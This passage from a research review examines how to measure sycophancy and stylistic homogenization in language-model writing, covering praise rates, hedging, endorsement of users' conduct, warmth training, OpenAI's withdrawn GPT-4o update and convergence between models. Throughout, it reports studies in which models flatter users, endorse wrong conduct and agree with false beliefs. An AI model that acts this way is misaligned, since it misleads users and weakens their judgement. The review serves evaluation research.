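Vennemeyer and colleagues applied SyPr to four models, using invented users who offered moral arguments, supposedly profound statements, or answers to maths, chemistry and economics problems. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise | Excessive, as a share of replies with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
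| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 37% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 16% |

For every model, the praise was not excessive in most replies that contained it. Claude praised users more often than GPT-5.4 but had a lower rate of excessive praise, so counting praise would rank the two in the opposite order from SyPr.

That reversal is doubtful, however. In the replies that the researchers labelled by hand, praise was excessive in 18.6% of Claude's and 17.0% of GPT-5.4's, a difference too small to rank them. GPT-5.4's SyPr figures are also inconsistent. Its published overall rate of excessive praise is 15.1%. Half the prompts ended with "What do you think?", and its rate was 15.2% with that question and 7.1% without it, which averages 11.2%. For each of the other models, the same calculation gives the published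 overall rate.

Adding "What do you think?" raised Claude's rate of excessive praise from 10.0% to 13.9%, while the share of its replies that contained any praise fell slightly. Measuring only the share of replies with praise would have shown a small improvement, even though excessive praise became more common.

The prompt's subject had a much larger effect. Claude's rate of excessive praise was 41.9% for moral reasoning and 0.3% for chemistry. At those rates, a test split evenly between moral reasoning and chemistry prompts would give an overall rate of 21%, and a test with 10% moral reasoning prompts and 90% chemistry prompts would give 4.5%.

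The models often called ordinary contributions insightful or nuanced, and this praise was excessive much more often than praise for completing a task successfully. A researcher who has only a word list could therefore count "insightful", "nuanced" and "profound" separately from "correct" and "well done". The first group is more likely to be flattery, but each instance still needs checking against the user's work.

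### One hedge, several meanings

Hedges are harder to interpret because they have useful functions that involve no sycophancy. These invented replies to the sales summary each contain one "might":

| Reply | Function of the hedge | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sales might fall again in spring." | Expresses uncertainty | No |
| "You might want to change 50% to 25%." | Makes a correction more polite | No |
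| "Some readers might calculate the rise differently." | Avoids saying that the figure is wrong | Yes |

The reply "Yes, it's ready to send" accepts the mistake without a hedge. A model that became more sycophantic could therefore hedge more often if it gave vague answers, or less often if it simply agreed.

We should expect some polite hedging from models trained on human writing. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites research showing that people soften difficult truths and avoid directness to protect their relationships. The softening can leave the truth intact, as in the second reply, or hide it, as in the third.

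The SyPr study has some indirect evidence that evasiveness and flattery go together. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested how well indirectness, meaning the avoidance of direct disagreement or criticism, identified replies with excessive praise. Indirectness had an AUROC of 0.732, while emotional validation had an AUROC of 0.481, about the same as guessing. But indirectness is a property of the whole reply, so the result doesn't show that a hedge count would work as well.

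A researcher can separate the functions of hedges by asking the same question while varying the belief the user states. Suppose a model uses 12 hedges per 1,000 words when the user states no belief, 11 when the user states a correct one and 20 when the user states a false one. If the model answers the neutral question correctly, uncertainty about the subject probably doesn't explain the extra hedges, because they appear only when the model has reason to contradict the user. The researcher can then check whether the hedged replies still give the correct answer. If they do, the model is being polite, and if they don't, it is avoiding disagreement.

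### Validation without warm words

A reply can be sycophantic without praising the user or literally agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong." The reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user but still offers approval, which a list of praise words would not detect.

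Cheng and colleagues found that, on average, 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only cases where the community had decided that they were. The models endorsed the user's conduct in 51% of these cases.

Hedging can distort the endorsement rate, which is calculated only from replies that explicitly endorse the user's action or explicitly decline to. On general advice questions, the median model had 885 such replies to 3,027 questions, so most replies were left out. Suppose 30 replies endorse the user, 20 object and 50 do neither. The rate is 30 ÷ 50 = 60%. If the model then makes 10 of its objections noncommittal, the rate rises to 30 ÷ 40 = 75%, although the number of endorsements is still 30.

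The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that its results also held when implicit endorsements were included. In conversations about personal conflicts, a sycophantic model also mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often than a non-sycophantic one. For advice about conflicts, the frequency of such mentions may indicate sycophancy better than either praise or hedges, but the analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

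Cheng and colleagues also tested whether warm wording caused sycophancy's effects on readers. They asked 804 people to imagine being in a conflict and gave each one a reply. The reply either endorsed the person's behaviour or did not, and was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Endorsement raised people's belief that they were in the right by about 2 points on a 7-point scale. Style had no significant effect on that belief or on people's willingness to repair the relationship.

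A neutral-sounding reply can therefore do the same kind of harm as a warm one, and a search for warm wording would miss it. The experiment doesn't show whether warm models are more likely to endorse bad behaviour, because the researchers chose each combination of style and content themselves.

### Training for warmth can increase false agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues tested that question for factual claims. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five models on the results. The warm models made more mistakes than the original versions on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories:

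| Added to the question | Extra errors in the warm models, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm wording and false agreement rose together, but the 11 points overstate the increase in false agreement. The warm models were about 7 points less accurate even when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 points are specific to questions with a false belief. A test of sycophancy alone would have missed this general loss of accuracy.

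Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations. Those models performed about as well as the originals or better, so further training alone can't explain the extra errors. Using a system prompt to ask models to be warm had effects similar to those of warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

The result is consistent with the separation of praise and agreement inside models, because training examples can affect two separate mechanisms at once. The warm replies contained empathy, informal language and validation as well as friendly wording, and validation is close to agreement, so the study does not show that adding praise alone would have the same effect.

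The warm models' replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals. If both contained the same amount of praise per reply, the warm models would have about 19% more praise per character.

### Could a praise counter have caught the GPT-4o update?

Flattery and other kinds of sycophancy increased together in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. The company released the update to ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the model as "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

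Counting praise would probably have revealed the flattery if OpenAI had run the same prompts on the old and new versions. Suppose the share of replies with praise had risen from 20% to 30%. With 500 prompts per version, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 5 percentage points, half the size of the rise. The actual rise is unknown because OpenAI's accounts give no praise rates.

The same counter would have missed much of the more dangerous behaviour. For example, the invented reply "Anyone would be furious, so hand in your notice today" contains no praise, but it fuels anger and encourages an impulsive decision. Finding such replies requires prompts about personal decisions and a coder who checks what the model endorses.

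It is less certain that a warning would have stopped the release. According to OpenAI, its standard evaluations generally looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. A praise count would have quantified the testers' concerns. But the update was also meant to improve the model's personality, so the company could have read an increase in praise as a success. To be useful, the check would have needed a limit set in advance and a rule that any model exceeding it be tested directly for sycophancy.

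OpenAI's early explanation also shows why user approval was a poor safeguard. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. If users tend to approve of agreeable replies, as OpenAI suggests they sometimes do, asking them whether they like the replies can't reveal sycophancy.

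### Whether people notice

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that sycophancy is a human concept about seeking approval through flattery, yet none of the measures they reviewed tests how people perceive the model's behaviour. Some measures may not even isolate a tendency to please, since a model that drops a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" might do so because its answers are unstable. They recommend more specific terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that don't measure perception.

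The objection has less force for false agreement than for praise. A model that agrees that a 25% rise is a 50% rise is wrong, whatever the user thinks of the reply. Users may also be poor judges of whether a model is sycophantic, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the sycophantic replies more and rated them higher in quality. But whether praise is excessive depends on human expectations. The teachers in the SyPr study provide some of the missing evidence, but they judged other people's conversations, not replies to their own work.

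*How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* introduces a questionnaire in which learners rate how sycophantic their AI tutor seems. It finds that learners who give higher ratings tend to depend more on AI. These impressions may not match how the tutor actually behaves.

A study could test that difference by having users rate how sycophantic the replies they receive seem, while independent raters check the same replies against an answer key. If users' ratings rose with the praise rate but not with false agreement, the praise rate would indicate how sycophantic a model seems to its users, but would be little help in judging whether its replies are true.

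## Measure homogenization separately from average change

Homogenization is a loss of variation, which an average can't show. If every text in a collection gains three hedges per 1,000 words, the average rises by three, but the texts differ from each other as much as before. If texts with many hedges lose some and texts with few gain some, the average can stay the same while most of the variation disappears.

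Three measures cover the different things people mean by homogenization:

- the spread of marker rates across one model's texts, compared with human texts for the same tasks;
- the distance between models that answer the same prompts;
- the spread of marker rates in human writing before and after models came into use.

Most published results on all three concern vocabulary, grammar or style in general. Very few concern hedges, boosters or praise.

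### Remove counting noise from the spread

Suppose human and model texts are each 2,000 words long and both average 5 hedges per 1,000 words. The standard deviation is 4.0 for the human texts and 2.0 for the model texts. The variances are therefore 16 and 4, so the raw ratio of model to human variance is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25.

Some of that variance is chance. A writer with a constant tendency to hedge might still use 8 hedges in one text and 13 in the next. If hedges fall at random, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. For rates per 1,000 words, this gives:

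noise variance = 1,000 × average rate ÷ words per text

Here the noise is 1,000 × 5 ÷ 2,000 = 2.5. Subtracting it from both variances gives a ratio of (4 − 2.5) ÷ (16 − 2.5) = 0.11. The model therefore has about a ninth of the human variance, rather than the quarter given by the uncorrected ratio.

The correction matters more for short texts. The next table keeps the underlying variances at 13.5 and 1.5 and changes only the length:

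| Words per text | Noise variance | Human variance | Model variance | Raw ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 25.0 | 38.5 | 26.5 | 0.69 |

At the length of a typical chat reply, an uncorrected comparison would hide most of the loss of variation. The corrected figure is also less reliable at that length, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If hedges cluster within texts, the Poisson formula removes too little noise. An alternative is to split each text in half and calculate the covariance between hedge rates in the two halves. Chance variation is mostly unrelated between the halves, so the covariance estimates the underlying variance directly.

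A change in the average can also change the variance. If a model halved the hedge rate of every text, the underlying variance would fall from 13.5 to 3.4, although the ratio between the highest and lowest hedge rates would stay the same. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, would also stay the same, at 0.73. In the original example, it is 0.73 for the human texts and 0.24 for the model's, so the model's texts also vary less relative to their average.

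The human figure also depends on how many people wrote the texts. A sample with one text per author includes the differences between authors, while a model is more like a single author. Such a sample is the right baseline for estimating what would happen if all its writers used the same model. Testing whether the model varies unusually little for a single writer requires several texts from each person.

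### Variety within one model

Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, collected 50 answers to each of about 5,000 prompts from 12 older models. The models' answers to the same prompt shared more words with each other than human texts did. GPT-4 was the most varied model and WizardLM-2-8x22B the least, but this ranking is uncertain because most models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and two of Google's ran at 1.0. The comparison with people is also limited because the human essays covered only 15 of the prompts.

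Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, made the fairer comparison with individual authors. They followed 412 people who had written abstracts, blog posts or news for at least five years, and had three models write texts matched to each person's topics and lengths. They measured how far each writer's yearly average moved. On features covering sentiment, readability and signs of personality, the human author moved further than the matched model in 76% to 97% of cases. On vocabulary, the model moved further in 67% to 80% of cases. Whether the models look flatter than people therefore depends on which features are measured. Sentiment is the closest of these to stance, but the study did not count stance markers.

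Hedging can even increase while a model's text becomes less varied and more predictable. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output. By the last round, hedges were 44% more frequent and question marks 92% less frequent. The model's perplexity on its own text, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, had fallen by 68%. Commercial developers don't train new releases this way, so these figures can't be used to estimate version drift.

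An average score can miss a loss of variation entirely. The benchmark by Milička and colleagues measures the average shift from human text, so a model that gave every text the human average would get a perfect score. Their plots of individual texts reveal more. Some continuations by the instruct version of Llama 3.1 bunch together at about −30 on Dimension 1 and 7.5 on Dimension 4, although the human texts they continue differ. Milička and colleagues regard these continuations as complete failures, so researchers should read them before treating the bunching as a uniform style.

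Continuations can also make a model look more varied than it is, because some of the spread in its hedge rate may come from the human openings. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports that models generally adapt to the style of the preceding conversation, in many cases more than people do. Base models generally adapted more than instruct models, so if an instruct model's continuations show less spread than a base model's, part of the difference may be that the instruct model imitates the openings less.

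### Variation between registers

A model may vary from text to text and still fail to adjust its stance to the situation. People hedge more in some registers than in others, and a model that uses nearly the same rate everywhere has lost that distinction. These rates are invented:

| Register | Human hedges per 1,000 words | Model hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 20 | 14 |
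| Personal advice | 12 | 13 |
| How-to instructions | 6 | 11 |
| Average | 12.7 | 12.7 |

The averages are equal, but the human rates have a range of 14 and the model's rates have a range of 3. A line that predicts the model's rate from the human rate has a slope of 0.21. A slope of 1 would mean that the model adjusts its hedging across registers as much as people do, and a slope of 0 would mean that its rate doesn't follow theirs. With so few registers, the slope is only a summary, so a study should also report the separate rates.

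Rallapalli and colleagues found that models change their general style with the register. Assistant tuning doesn't always make registers more alike, either. Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo in chat mode with the same model in completion mode. In chat mode, fiction moved further from informational writing on the first two dimensions, where it already lay at the opposite end, while news and academic prose stayed roughly where they were. The completion version had also been through RLHF, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of training. It also covers general style, not stance markers.

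### Distance between models

Models can differ from human text in the same direction without being close to each other. If people use 12 hedges per 1,000 words, one model uses 10 and another uses 4, both models hedge less than people, but the first model's rate is closer to the human rate than to the second model's.

Milička and colleagues found this combination in general style. Most models shifted English texts in the same direction on several dimensions, yet models from the same company usually did not cluster together. All the Claude models fell in one large cluster, but it also contained various GPT and Gemini models. The system prompt could matter more than the release. With the long ChatGPT prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo clustered with GPT-4 and GPT-4o rather than with GPT-3.5 Turbo under a short prompt.

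Reinhart and colleagues found a clearer resemblance between related models. They trained a classifier to identify the source of a text and recorded its errors in a confusion matrix, a table that shows which sources were mistaken for which others. Most errors were between different sizes of the same model. The two results are compatible because sizes of one release share much of their training, while one company's models may be several generations apart. Milička and colleagues also grouped models by their average scores on six dimensions, which can be similar for models that differ on many individual features.

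Larger classification studies also find distinct styles:

- Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, identified which of five assistants wrote a text 97.1% of the time, mainly from its words. The differences persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the texts.
- Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, identified models from eight families 81% of the time. Accuracy was still 56% after a full paraphrase and the removal of formatting, capitals and punctuation, when guessing would give 12.5%.
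- Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, could tell models apart even when they had trained on exactly the same data. Differences as small as the random seed were enough.

Modarres and colleagues also compared pairs of Llama models, including successive versions, and told them apart 61% to 72% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 81% for the eight families, because guessing between two models is right half the time. Correcting for chance with the kappa formula gives 0.79 for the families and 0.23 to 0.44 for the Llama pairs. Choosing among eight sources is usually harder than choosing between two, so the families are probably further apart than these numbers suggest. A model isn't always similar to the one it was derived from. The classifier separated a Mistral model from its smaller distilled version 99.6% of the time.

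*Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compares six models from a 2024 collection with six from a 2026 collection, using the same prompts. The two groups differed in style, but each model also had its own profile, which the paper describes as an idiolect, the term for one person's habitual way of using a language. In the 2026 group, contractions ranged from about 1.2 to 30 per 1,000 words. An average for "AI writing" would describe few of these models well. The models in the two groups also differ in size and developer, so the shift between groups is not simply an effect of time.

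They also cite an earlier test by Rudnicka with Burrows's Delta, which measures the distance between texts by how often they use common words. A sample of ChatGPT's texts about diabetes was 0.92 from ChatGPT's full set and 1.49 from Gemini's. A Gemini sample was 0.84 from Gemini's set and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. Each sample came from one of the sets it was compared with, so it probably matched that set somewhat more closely than new texts would.

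High classification accuracy doesn't rule out convergence, because it depends on spread as well as distance. In this invented example, hedge rates follow a bell curve and a classifier uses nothing else:

| Pair | Difference in average rate | Standard deviation within each writer | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 4 | 4 | 69% |
| Two models | 2 | 1 | 84% |

The models are more alike than the people are, but they are easier to tell apart because each model is so consistent. This may explain why models can have recognisable idiolects and still resemble each other. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), 12 *New York Times* writers differed more in grammar from each other than from the models, while the models differed very little from each other. Researchers measuring convergence should therefore report the difference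 in marker rates, not just a classifier's accuracy.

### Variety in human writing

Model use can make human writing more varied before it makes it less so. Suppose the underlying variance of hedge rates is 13.5 among people and 1.5 in a model's texts, and a growing share of published texts comes from the model:

| Share from the model | Variance if both have the same average | Variance if the model averages 8 more hedges |
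|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 25% | 10.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 23.5 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the last column, variance rises at first because the collection contains two distinct groups, so an early increase would not rule out homogenization.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on rewriting in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. Rewriting reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50% where the change was significant, while the meaning stayed close to the original. In one condition, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

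These figures concern style in general. The complexity score combines four vocabulary measures with the average distance between grammatically linked words, and includes no stance markers. Several of the vocabulary measures depend on text length, so rewriting texts to more similar lengths could reduce the variance by itself. A polished text might keep all its author's hedges and still count towards the 21% to 50%.

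The same researchers tracked more than 770,000 stories, local news articles and abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release, monthly variance began to fall for stories and news, and fell faster for abstracts, where it was already falling. The amount of apparently AI-written text predicted later falls in variance for stories and abstracts but not for news. The prediction for stories is fragile because the model estimates 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. Average complexity also rose over the same period, and because some of the measures have an upper limit, that rise could have reduced the variance.

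Editing can change the average and the variety at the same time. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), different models' edits moved essays in the same direction and made them less diverse. In the same study, extensive AI use moved essays from arguing for or against a proposal to a neutral position, which is a change in position rather than in stance markers.

A rise in particular words is weaker evidence of homogenization. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, identified the words that GPT-4.1 mini overuses when it continues news sentences. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, the top 20 overused words became more frequent in news in 26 of the 34 languages. Across all 34, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, while the frequency of words the model uses about as often as people do fell by 4.5%. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the overused words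 in 24 languages. These results show a shared change in averages, but the study did not measure whether news articles became more alike.

### What happened to hedging in research abstracts

In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) measured hedges and boosters in a study of 638,937 preprints (papers posted before peer review). They calculated monthly averages up to April 2026 for abstracts from three parts of arXiv and from the medical site medRxiv. They then tested whether the trend changed when ChatGPT came out, and separately compared the 2023–2024 averages with a continuation of the pre-ChatGPT trend. Both results are in standard deviations of the monthly averages before ChatGPT. An asterisk marks a significant result.

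| Corpus | Hedging: change in yearly trend | Hedging: 2023–2024 against old trend | Certainty words: change in yearly trend | Certainty words: 2023–2024 against old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, AI | −1.31* | +0.09 | +1.10 | +3.43* |
| arXiv, quantitative biology | −0.56* | −0.94* | +0.65 | +2.46* |
| arXiv, statistics | −0.98* | −0.89* | +0.70* | +1.50* |
| medRxiv | +0.81* | +0.91* | +1.39* | +1.98* |

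The hedging trend turned downwards in the three arXiv corpora and upwards in medRxiv, although the hedging rate in arXiv's AI papers in 2023–2024 was still almost exactly what the old trend predicted. Certainty words were more frequent than expected in all four corpora. In medRxiv, hedges also exceeded the old trend, so its authors didn't simply replace one with the other. However, the medRxiv data begin only in June 2019, and the pandemic may have made that baseline unusual.

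None of these figures measures variety among individual abstracts. The standard deviations describe how much the monthly average moved. The opposite trends also don't show that medicine and the arXiv fields are growing apart, because that depends on their starting rates. If medical abstracts began with 8 hedges per 1,000 words and AI abstracts with 12, a rise in medicine and a fall in AI would bring them closer together. If the starting rates were reversed, the same trends would move them further apart.

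In the study, sentences within the same abstract became more alike in grammatical depth, relative to the earlier trend, in all four corpora. But Hubarava and Ineichen do not think their results directly demonstrate homogenization, and the timing alone can't show that language models caused the changes. A researcher could use the same abstracts to test directly whether stance has become more homogeneous, by calculating the variance of hedge rates across each month's abstracts, subtracting the counting noise and comparing the trend before and after November 2022.

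### Are models converging in stance?

No published study seems to have tested whether successive releases or rival models are converging in their use of hedges, boosters and praise. The closest evidence comes from Findeis and colleagues, who describe convergence in compliments, but it covers average scores, not the spread of praise across each model's replies. The peer-review test suggests divergence in hedging, since GPT-6 Astra moved far from both its predecessors and its rivals.

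Saved replies from a version-tracking study would be enough to fill the gap. The invented rates below are hedges per 1,000 words for three developers' models on the same prompts:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Average rate | Average distance between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier releases | 10 | 16 | 22 | 16 | 8.0 |
| Later releases | 15 | 17 | 19 | 17 | 2.7 |

The average hardly changes, but the models move much closer together. Two batches of replies from one model would also differ slightly, so the researcher should measure that difference and treat it as the lower limit for the distance between models. They should also calculate distances separately for each register, using the same developers at both dates, because one unusual newcomer could make the group appear to diverge.
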